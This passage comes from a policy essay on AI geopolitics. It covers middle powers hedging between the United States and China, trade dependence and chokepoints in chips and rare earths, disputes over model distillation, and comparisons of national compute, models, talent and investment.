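This calculation adds the two gains together, which makes sense if the country uses American models in its laboratories and Chinese equipment in its ports, but less sense if the two offers are substitutes. A tax office with one good language model gains nothing from a second that does the same work less well. In that case, a country that hedges gets 10 if Washington keeps it and 3 if Washington excludes it. Its average gain is 10 − 7p, which is less than 10 if there is any risk of exclusion.

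The June cut-off suggests that siding with Washington isn't safe either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a loyal country loses American access and has no Chinese system ready. Loyalty is now worth 9. Hedging can then be the better choice even when the two offers are perfect substitutes, because the Chinese system is a backup. Tran likewise compares hedging to insurance. In exchange for this protection, the country accepts a somewhat higher risk of losing the better system.

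China might also exclude hedgers. If there is a 20% chance of that, the country can expect only 2.4 from the Chinese side, so a smaller American threat is enough to make hedging a mistake.

| Assumption, with A = 10 and C = 3 | Siding with Washington | Hedging | Hedging pays while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains add up | 10 | 13 − 10p | 0.30 |
| China also excludes hedgers, with a 20% chance | 10 | 12.4 − 10p | 0.24 |
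| Chinese access adds only 1 while American access lasts | 10 | 11 − 8p | 0.125 |
| The offers are perfect substitutes | 10 | 10 − 7p | never |
| The gains add up, and loyal countries face a 10% risk | 9 | 13 − 10p | 0.40 |
| Perfect substitutes, and loyal countries face a 10% risk | 9 | 10 − 7p | 0.14 |

The frontier premium sets the size of C relative to A. If Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones, so that C was 8, a hedger whose gains added up could accept any risk below 80%. If the American lead grew until C was 1, the hedger could accept only risks below 10%.

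Nobody knows p, and Washington is trying to raise it by telling partners to pick a side. How far Washington would go depends partly on what it thinks the contest is about. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that expects AI to decide wars will guard its best systems closely, including from third countries. A government that wants the world to run on American technology loses customers whenever it excludes someone. The number of hedgers should matter too. Washington would lose little by excluding Kazakhstan, but excluding thirty countries would leave thirty markets to China. Hedging is therefore safer when others do it, which gives hedgers a reason to stick together.

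A country can also use some Chinese AI without joining anything. On 24 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights, which ORF Middle East calls a Chinese counter-offer to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. A ministry can download such a model without signing an agreement that might annoy Washington. This makes hedging easier, but China gets less loyalty in return.

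South Korea shows how hard it is to tell hedging from siding. In 2024 more than half of its chip exports went to China, while the United States guaranteed its security. When Washington restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories. Tran sees this as successful hedging, because Washington did not want to push such an important supplier toward Beijing. But Washington could withdraw the waivers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might. Carnegie Endowment (2026) instead describes South Korea as using its alignment with the United States to gain industry and bargaining power. The waivers fit both readings. A case in which Seoul had to refuse an important American request would distinguish between them, but South Korea has worked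 hard to avoid one.

For some countries, taking a side may be the better choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging. It describes alignment as the most strategically coherent route for many middle powers, since a committed partner can ask for guaranteed access and lower prices. In the example, this would make A larger for loyal countries than for hedgers.

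### Who counts as a middle power, and whether they can agree

Carney's advice assumes a recognisable group of countries that could combine, but analysts disagree about which countries belong to it. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum definition that places middle powers below the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which excludes France and Britain. Yet France and Britain top the ranking that Schwab and colleagues used to choose their countries. Their list shares ten countries and the EU with Chatham House's. Chatham House adds six others, including Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and Schwab and colleagues add nine, including Brazil, Taiwan and Kenya. Neither lists the Netherlands separately, although ASML is based there.

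Clingendael's *Middle Power and Powerlessness on a changing World Stage* (2026) treats middle power as a spectrum. The lack of a clear threshold is more of a problem for analysts than for governments, which can sign a deal on memory chips without agreeing where middle power begins. But an analyst who writes that "middle powers" have leverage may be thinking of the Netherlands, so the claim gives little reason to think that Peru has leverage too.

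Middle powers disagree over their interests. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* finds no single movement among them, though small coalitions form around particular issues. Oxford Political Review likewise finds that they work together more easily on specific industries than on principles. Canada's new AI strategy, for instance, names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Japan as partners alongside several European states, and these countries have very different governments and different relations with China.

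The great powers can exploit such differences. Participants at a Stanford workshop in June 2026 discussed a "third stack" of AI technology independent of American and Chinese suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might see it as a security threat and offer separate deals to the countries involved. Each would be tempted to accept, because a country that holds out while the others make deals gets the worst terms. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* suggests that coalitions should therefore make binding decisions by majority vote and penalise members that do not contribute.

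Hedging conflicts with bargaining as a coalition. A state hedges to keep its options open, but a coalition that can bargain with Washington needs members who have given up some of their options, because the coalition's threats are less credible the more freely members can leave.

The best argument for shifting coalitions is that states can bind themselves on one issue and remain free on the rest. Higgott (2026) finds that today's middle powers already hedge issue by issue. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* uses a new database of agreements between middle powers and finds that those on technology are increasing rapidly. This increase shows that governments want alternatives, but not that they would stand by each other under pressure, since many such agreements are easy to sign.

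### Leicht's critique

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes mainly about AI and middle powers, thinks these countries are in a bad position and that much of the advice they get would make it worse. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, countries without a leading AI company will suffer the disruption from AI and capture few of the gains. Their attempts to regulate the companies that build the best models achieve little. The EU's AI Act has run into repeated delays, and no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as vital. Leicht also thinks the urge to build a national version of everything will leave these countries on a "permanent periphery".

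In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that American allies do better by taking on useful roles in a shared, American-led supply chain than by attempting independence through projects that are "expensive, speculative, and dangerous". In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball (2026) also urge middle powers to focus on using AI well, which they think is the race in which these countries can compete and even lead.

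According to the podcast host Tom Reed, Leicht says allied democracies should build their own leading models together, for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, more than private American investment in AI in 2024. Rich democracies could afford it, but Leicht doubts it will happen. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, he said Washington would resist a version that published its models openly. American officials would worry about terrorists and hostile states getting the models, and American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

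Compute is another obstacle, since all countries besides the United States and China have less than a quarter of the world's supply combined. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026), speakers at a May 2026 panel that included Leicht said that limited investment and reliance on American companies were also holding Europe back. If AI progress is fast, even a coalition that catches up once may soon fall behind again. The forecasting model in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines which countries prevail, and that the leader's advantage grows once AI does most AI research, which would leave a coalition that starts late with little influence.

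guywj replies that a coalition based on chokepoints needs no leading model of its own. It would control things that the American companies need to build theirs, so the faster AI advanced, the more it would cost them to lose a supplier. guywj concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but points out that it could do the same to a joint project to build models. If that objection defeats one plan it defeats both, and the chokepoints already exist.

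Leicht's criticism of regulation is harder to rebut with what governments have done so far. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have provisions in at least three of four areas, which include testing models and reporting serious accidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no law outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. That largely supports Leicht's view that these states can govern how people use AI but not how American companies build it. Schwab and colleagues reply that governments can still influence developers through what they demand as buyers, particularly if several large economies demand the same evidence of safety.

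Leicht could also disagree with the Brookings proposals about buying rules. He accepts rules that require the same evidence from every supplier, but thinks that favouring domestic suppliers is a first step toward protectionism that would lock in a country's disadvantage. Reciprocal procurement would favour the coalition's suppliers in much the same way. If their products stayed a year behind, hospitals and ministries across the coalition would be using worse AI to keep those suppliers in business. Whether that is worth it depends on how often Washington is likely to repeat what it did in June.

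### Which of the five claims this position denies

People who stress shifting coalitions deny that every other important state sides with the United States or China, that these alignments last, and that a state that sides with one power on AI also sides with it on trade, security and research. They can still accept, as the Brookings paper does, that AI capability is concentrated in two states. Liu rejects the idea that one side's gain is the other's loss, but the case for hedging doesn't depend on rejecting it. If a great power counts every partner its rival wins as its own loss, it has more reason to compete for swing states.

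The claim that other states do not take sides is most convincing for countries such as Kazakhstan, Singapore and India, which deal with both the United States and China and have promised neither to stop dealing with the other. It is least convincing for the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control important chokepoints but rely on the United States for their security. If only countries without such chokepoints hedge, the fixed bloc model could still be right about the most advanced chips.

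## The case for mutual dependence as the better frame

Japan belongs to Pax Silica and relies on the United States for its defence, so under the fixed-bloc model the United States should help when China puts pressure on it. In November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might threaten Japan's survival and justify using its armed forces. China responded with strict limits on rare-earth exports to Japan. *Как Китай использует торговую войну Трампа в своих интересах*, the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that Washington gave Tokyo only symbolic support because it did not want to worsen relations with Beijing. A year later the limits were still in force and Japan's stocks of critical minerals were shrinking.

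The United States needs Chinese rare earths too. People who stress mutual dependence think that who depends on whom, and for what, is a better predictor of what governments do than their alliances are. The Japanese case can't settle the matter, because President Trump has also been reluctant to help allies when he needed nothing from China. But cases like it are hard to explain with the fixed-bloc model.

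### How unequal trade gives one side power

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany used trade to gain power over its neighbours. He accepted that both sides usually gain from trade but denied that this makes trade politically harmless, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *geoeconomics and rethinking the logic of trade* (2026).

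Hirschman described two ways trade gives a country power. Through the "supply effect", imports strengthen a country directly by supplying what it needs for war, such as oil or metals. The "influence effect" comes from the ability to stop trading. If Bulgaria would suffer badly from losing the German market, Germany can ask for something in return for keeping it open.

The influence effect depends on how unequal the two countries' losses would be if trade stopped. In 1938 Germany supplied 52% of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59% of its exports, but trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2% of Germany's own. Ending that trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only inconvenient for Germany. Germany also paid high prices for crops that its neighbours could not easily sell elsewhere, so they had more to lose and their exporters had a reason to lobby for good relations with Berlin.

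The United States and China both have huge economies and many trading partners, so neither is in Bulgaria's position overall, but each is in something like it for particular goods. American companies and the American military need Chinese rare earths, and Chinese AI companies want American chips. The dependence is mutual only in that each country has a one-sided dependence on the other, for different goods.

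### Hubs

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, considered the networks that carry money, data and goods among many countries. These networks tend to develop hubs because a newcomer gains most by connecting to whatever everyone else already uses. The largest hub therefore attracts still more users, and a better competitor can fail because nobody wants to move there alone.

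Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telex and did not intend to build a political weapon.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, reading payment records to trace terrorist funding and excluding Iranian banks.

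To exploit a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. The United States could compel internet companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it had no comparable means of making them cut whole countries off. The European Union has often had trouble exploiting SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, because EU financial regulation is too fragmented for it to do so unless its members agree. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no government controls the whole trade, although closing a narrow strait can still block part of it.

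Both effects occur in AI. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the company that runs it can see every request and can close the account. A company that releases an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded it. China's export licences for rare earths let it monitor trade as well as block it, because applicants have to tell Chinese officials who will use the material and what for. China has worried that American chips could be used against it in the same ways. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied.

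Farrell and Newman have since written about chips directly. Farrell's *Public Writing* lists a 2023 essay whose title describes the United States as having "stumbled into" using them as a weapon against China. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell discusses ASML, whose most advanced machines China already cannot buy. Asked about the company's status as a chokepoint, an ASML vice-president said, "I don't want to be choked." Congress is now advancing the MATCH Act, which aims to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China some less advanced machines as well. China might retaliate by withholding rare earths.

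ASML is also a problem for the dependence frame. The United States and China both want its machines, and market structure doesn't explain why the Dutch government refuses them only to China. The Dutch alliance with Washington, and Dutch dependence on it for security, explain that much better. Farrell and Newman allow for this, noting that governments have to cooperate when the important hubs lie in several countries. The dependence frame can identify which countries are able to cut off others, but predicting whether they will do so often requires looking at their alliances too.

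Their most recent essay on the subject, written with Yeling Tan for the November/December 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, says that policymakers who once ignored chokepoints now have trouble seeing anything else. According to Farrell, the Trump administration warns allies about depending on China while looking for ways to exploit their dependence on the United States. If exploiting dependence works on allies as well as rivals, relationships become harder to sort into friendly and hostile ones.

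### When a dependence gives leverage

Most dependencies give little leverage. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three tests for a real chokepoint. A country or a group of close allies must have a near monopoly, buyers must be unable to find substitutes quickly, and cutting off supply must hurt the target much more than the supplier.

| Market | Share | Time to find substitutes | Cost of using it |
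|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths, from China | About 90% of world refining | Two years on the US Treasury Secretary's forecast, but a typical mine takes nine | China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024 |
| AI chips, from Nvidia | Over 85% of the world market | Probably years for the best chips | Lost sales, mainly for Nvidia |
| Medical masks, from China in 2020 | About three-quarters of US imports | Months | Small, because China kept the masks for its own people |
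| The US market, for Canada | Over 75% of Canadian exports | Years, because pipelines cannot be moved | About $700 per American household from a 25% tariff |

Masks did not work as a weapon because the US could soon replace the missing supply. American shops ran out in early 2020, but masks were plentiful again by the summer, and within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. The US market does not work as a weapon against Canada because Americans need Canadian oil and car parts. Trump exempted most Canadian goods from his 25% tariff soon after announcing it.

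Rare earths pass all three tests. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the American supply of just one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. China would give up at most a few billion dollars in sales. The real difference may be smaller. When China restricted rare earths in 2025, some car factories stopped work but the American economy kept growing, although companies had stocks to draw on and China kept granting some licences. Even a tenth of the estimated damage would be many times what China stood to lose.

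### Why dual-use goods make this worse

Governments could live with these dependencies more easily if they could keep military trade separate from other trade. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a list of strategic goods that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc, while American farmers sold the Soviet Union grain, which was fairly easy to distinguish from military goods.

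The same AI chip can train a shopping assistant or a program that picks targets from drone video. The seller can ask how the buyer plans to use it, but the buyer can change its plans, rent the chip to somebody else or obey an order from its government. Rare-earth magnets raise the same difficulty for China. Froman points out in *America is risking its biggest asset* that they go into everything from car seats to missile nose cones. Jahara Matisek, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, says in ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* that much of the American military depends on metals that pass through China at some stage.

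Dual use brings Hirschman's two effects into conflict. If the United States sells China chips, Chinese companies come to rely on them, and Washington gains influence because it can threaten to stop selling. But China also gets the computing power, which its army can use. If Washington refuses to sell, it denies China the computing power but gives up the influence.

American officials are divided over this choice. Fishman describes one group around Secretary of State Marco Rubio that wants tighter controls to slow Chinese AI, and another that would rather sell chips until China is "addicted" to them, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it. Fishman thinks either approach can make sense, depending on the aim. If the aim is to deter China from invading Taiwan, the United States should build up Chinese dependence and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve. If the aim is to weaken China's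 forces in advance, it should cut off the chips now, but it cannot fully do both with the same chips.

The same difficulty applies to AI models. In June 2026, Washington issued an order to Anthropic that cited a possible way around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as the first American export control on an AI model. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone, including Americans. By Fishman's third test, that made the models a poor chokepoint, at least until companies can separate foreign users from American ones.

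### Chips and minerals, 2018–2026

Farrell and Newman wrote shortly after the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from buying American parts. Washington soon relented, but the ban appeared to make the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

The Biden administration went much further in October 2022, restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also applied abroad, so a Taiwanese factory using American tools needed American permission to make such chips for a Chinese customer. Nvidia designed slower chips to comply, and in 2023 the administration tightened the rules to cover those too.

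China responded by restricting exports of materials. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite, and in December 2024 it banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. When Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025, China imposed its own tariffs and required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short. In May the two governments agreed to lower their tariffs.

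Froman says the mineral controls helped force the American retreat, and Reuters describes China's near-monopolies as a retaliatory weapon in the tariff war. The retreat probably had other causes too. The fight also unsettled the bond market, and tariffs that high would have hurt American importers even if China had kept selling them magnets without restriction.

A second round began in October 2025, when China announced much wider controls, including on the know-how for processing rare earths, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff. Within weeks the two presidents met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The truce was still holding in November 2026, according to Minval Politika.

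Washington loosened its restrictions on chip sales at the same time. It had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer. In December it decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year*, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. That would be up to about 750,000 chips in total. In July 2026 an American trade official said that very few had reached China or Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

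It is hard to explain with the fixed bloc model why the United States would offer China its second-best chips, and perhaps harder to explain why China would turn them away. Concerns about dependence can explain both. If some American officials want China addicted to American chips, the Chinese government has a reason to refuse them, and Chinese chipmakers need the customers that Nvidia would otherwise take. The public record also doesn't rule out that China is blocking the chips as a bargaining move and would let them in once it got something in return.

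On 19 November 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States will restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, reported. If "advanced" includes the H200, the restriction will have little immediate effect, because Beijing was already preventing those sales. It would matter more later if China decided it wanted the chips.

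The sequence counts against the claim that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In May 2025 both governments stepped back from a fight that was damaging them both. In a zero-sum contest, one of them would have been winning and had no reason to stop.

But dependence did not start the conflict. China dominated rare earths, and American companies dominated AI chips, for years before either government used its position against the other on this scale. The main change over those years was in the rivalry between the two countries. Dependence explains fairly well how they chose to put pressure on each other and why they agreed to truces, but the two-sided view is still needed to explain why they wanted to apply pressure.

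### Copying models through their outputs

The United States and China also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions, such as programming tasks or math problems, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its parameters and with much less compute than it took to develop them. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones.

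The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train its R1 model, but said the web pages it trained on might have included text generated by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

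The American companies have an interest in these accusations, because they compete with the Chinese ones and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter chip controls. Only the American companies have the account records. But ordinary customers would have little reason to use fake accounts on that scale, and a competitor has an obvious motive. It is harder to say how much distillation contributes. Chinese companies have published important methods of their own, and training on another model's answers still requires a good base model.

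If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, Chinese companies need continued access to American models, and the United States could use that need as leverage by closing accounts. That leverage would be hard to use, because the answers that train a competitor look much like the answers that customers pay for, and a company that blocked every suspicious user would lose honest ones too. If distillation contributes little, closing the accounts would give American companies some commercial benefit but hardly slow China.

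The United States also depends on Chinese AI to some extent. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model because it was good, fast and cheap. This gives Beijing very little leverage, because Airbnb could switch to another model in weeks.

### Whether the dependence is temporary

Both countries are trying to escape their dependence on each other. Fishman argues in an earlier book that the world can have only two of three things at once: economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition. Mint's *Hormuz is just one of many chokepoints* explains that during the Cold War, each bloc kept its security by trading little with the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, there was less competition, so countries could trade freely and still feel secure. Now that competition has returned, governments have to give up some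 trade or some security.

If they give up the trade, mutual dependence may describe only the years it takes two blocs to separate. Fishman himself expects the current period of economic warfare to end as chokepoints stop providing leverage, over a decade or so. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the blocs separate.

Some chokepoints do loosen quickly. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers in early 2026, and by October about 40% of the region's crude oil was travelling by other routes, up from 17% before the war, according to figures Froman cites from the data company Kpler. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already had pipelines and ports they could expand.

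Minerals are taking much longer. The Trump administration says it has approved more than $40 billion of critical mineral deals since January 2025, and Vice-President JD Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries in February 2026 to discuss breaking China's hold on rare earths. Bessent thinks the United States can escape that hold in two years. A mine alone would not be enough, because, as Matisek explains, somebody also has to crush the ore, separate and refine it, turn it into metal, and make the alloys and parts. China could remain the only large supplier at any one of these steps.

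Japan's experience suggests that Bessent is too optimistic. China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths during a dispute in 2010. Japan then built up stocks, paid for a mine and refinery abroad, and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. Fifteen years later, Chinese export limits could still run down Japan's stocks. Other countries are now making a bigger and more urgent effort, so they may do better, but they are all competing for the same few mines and refineries outside China.

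The evidence on chips is mixed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, but that doesn't show that Huawei has replaced the lost sales. Phenomenal World (2025), an online magazine, judged that American chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. China's refusal of the H200 also suggests some confidence in its own chips, though a government can turn away a better product to protect a worse one. China has so far shifted much of its dependence from chips to the machines that make them. The Chinese factories making substitute chips still use imported machines, which is why the MATCH Act would hurt those factories.

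The aim may be insurance rather than complete independence. After the United States restricted Russia's access to its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman sees it as an insurance policy that China could expand in a crisis, not an attempt to replace the dollar. A country with such insurance keeps trading and is harder to threaten. If the two countries take similar precautions for chips and minerals, their dependence on each other could weaken considerably without their economies separating. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, links today's efforts to make chips at home, stockpile rare earths and buy from friendly countries to Hirschman's supply effect.

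In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised himself for having paid too little attention to how dependence creates forces that work against it. A dominant country has many other concerns, while a dependent one thinks about its dependence constantly and works hard to escape it. This fits China after the ZTE ban and the United States after the magnet shortage, but it also supports the objection.

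The two dependencies are unlikely to shrink at the same rate, though, and this could make the next few years more dangerous. Suppose that cutting off American chips would do 50 units of harm to China and 5 to the United States, and that cutting off Chinese minerals would do 60 to the United States and 2 to China. If Washington cut off chips and Beijing retaliated by cutting off minerals, the United States would suffer 65 units of harm and China 52, so neither has much reason to start. If new mines and refineries then reduced the American harm from a mineral cutoff to 10, the United States would suffer only 15 in the same exchange, and China still 52. A president who cared mostly about staying ahead of China might accept that.

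| | American loss | Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both depend heavily on each other | 65 | 52 |
| The United States has replaced most Chinese minerals | 15 | 52 |
| China has replaced most American chips | 65 | 12 |
| Both have found substitutes | 15 | 12 |

China would have the advantage if it replaced most American chips first. The slower country also has a reason to use its leverage before losing it. The two governments could reach the last row, where neither can do the other much harm, only by passing through one of the rows above it or by ending their dependence at about the same speed. Neither knows how fast the other is moving.

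## How far AI capability is concentrated in two countries

How far the United States and China are ahead of everyone else in AI depends on whether one measures chips, models, money or researchers. In chips, China is closer to the rest of the world than to the United States.

### Compute

Segal credits the United States with three-quarters of world compute. That figure is its share of "GPU cluster performance" in May 2025, when China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together to work on the same job. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI. It added up the speed of the clusters it could find in each country. China publishes little about its clusters, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a minimum.

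In October 2026 Epoch published new estimates, based on customs records, of where AI compute has gone. The method works because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were slower models.

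That leaves nearly a fifth of the compute for all other countries combined. This is more than China received, but none of them has nearly as much as China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the whole European Union below 5%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't settle who uses it, because companies rent computing power over the internet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. It puts the share at a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models. (In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for supplying chips to such data centres.) So some of what the customs figures credit to Malaysia should count as China's.

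Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's top speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

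At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips, and five American companies owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of known clusters, by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute supplied since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% |
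| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Data centres of all kinds, end of 2025 | Over 50 gigawatts | 31 gigawatts |

The last row comes from BCG, a consulting firm that compared countries' strength in AI in 2026 and concluded that China had "continued to close the gap on compute power". Epoch's figures suggest the opposite. They disagree mainly because BCG found no comparable international figures for AI compute. It instead used a score for how freely each country can buy the best chips and the capacity of all data centres, so a data centre that stores bank records counts the same as one that trains models. BCG itself cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI compute as China, so Epoch's measure is better on this point.

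China's data centres and power stations could help it expand its AI capability later if it had enough chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's largest supplier of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

### Models and researchers

China does much better when one counts models. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 "notable" models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Segal. Notable models are those in Epoch's database, which includes a model if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or researchers cited it widely. A small model with a clever new method can count as much as the best model in the world. The writer Dror Poleg therefore weights the models in the database by the compute used to train them, and finds that the United States and China account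 for nearly all of it.

Another approach is to compare the best model from each country. Arena is a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model scored 1,503 there and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Heffernan gives the gap as 2.7%, but a percentage means little on this scale.

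China manages this with about a tenth of the world's compute partly because most chips are used for other work. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies use only part of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs services such as advertising and video recommendations. A country with far less total compute can still gather enough chips in one place to train a strong model.

Counts of AI researchers depend on whether they go by where people studied or where they work. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented ones. BCG counts by workplace, using the institutions of the 2,000 leading researchers and the number of people on LinkedIn with AI job titles, and finds that talent is one of America's main strengths. The LinkedIn count probably understates China's talent, since LinkedIn closed its last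 Chinese service in 2023. BCG puts China ahead on research papers, with about a third of the most-cited 10% of AI publications.

Talent is also the easiest of these advantages to lose. If the United States became less welcoming to foreign researchers, its share of AI talent could fall within a few years, while its data centres would remain.

### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Heffernan cites. That 23-to-one ratio makes China look much weaker than it is.

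This is partly because the Chinese state does some of what venture capitalists do in California. National and local governments run "guidance funds", which use public money to buy stakes in young companies. Counts of private investment leave that money out, so BCG adds government venture funds to its Chinese total.

The figure also leaves out what established companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue, which lets them build data centres without outside investors. Goldman Sachs expects the five largest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of about 7.5 to one. Even that ratio may overstate the gap in what the money buys, because engineers and buildings cost less in China, although imported chips don't.

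Other countries are further behind. The EU's InvestAI programme is meant to raise €200 billion over several years, and BCG expects the big American companies to spend more than three times that in 2026 alone.

### Making the best models and having good ones

The numbers so far show who can build leading AI. Most users need only a good enough model, and how soon they can get one is a separate question.

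In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models, which can be downloaded, take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model since May 2024, Raschka compared the date its weights became public with the date a closed model first reached the same score. All the scores came from one fixed version of a benchmark index, so that older and newer models were comparable. The lag was mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

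Open models' lag behind closed ones is shortest on the day an open model is released, because closed models keep improving until the next open one comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. A newer Anthropic model had moved further ahead, with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

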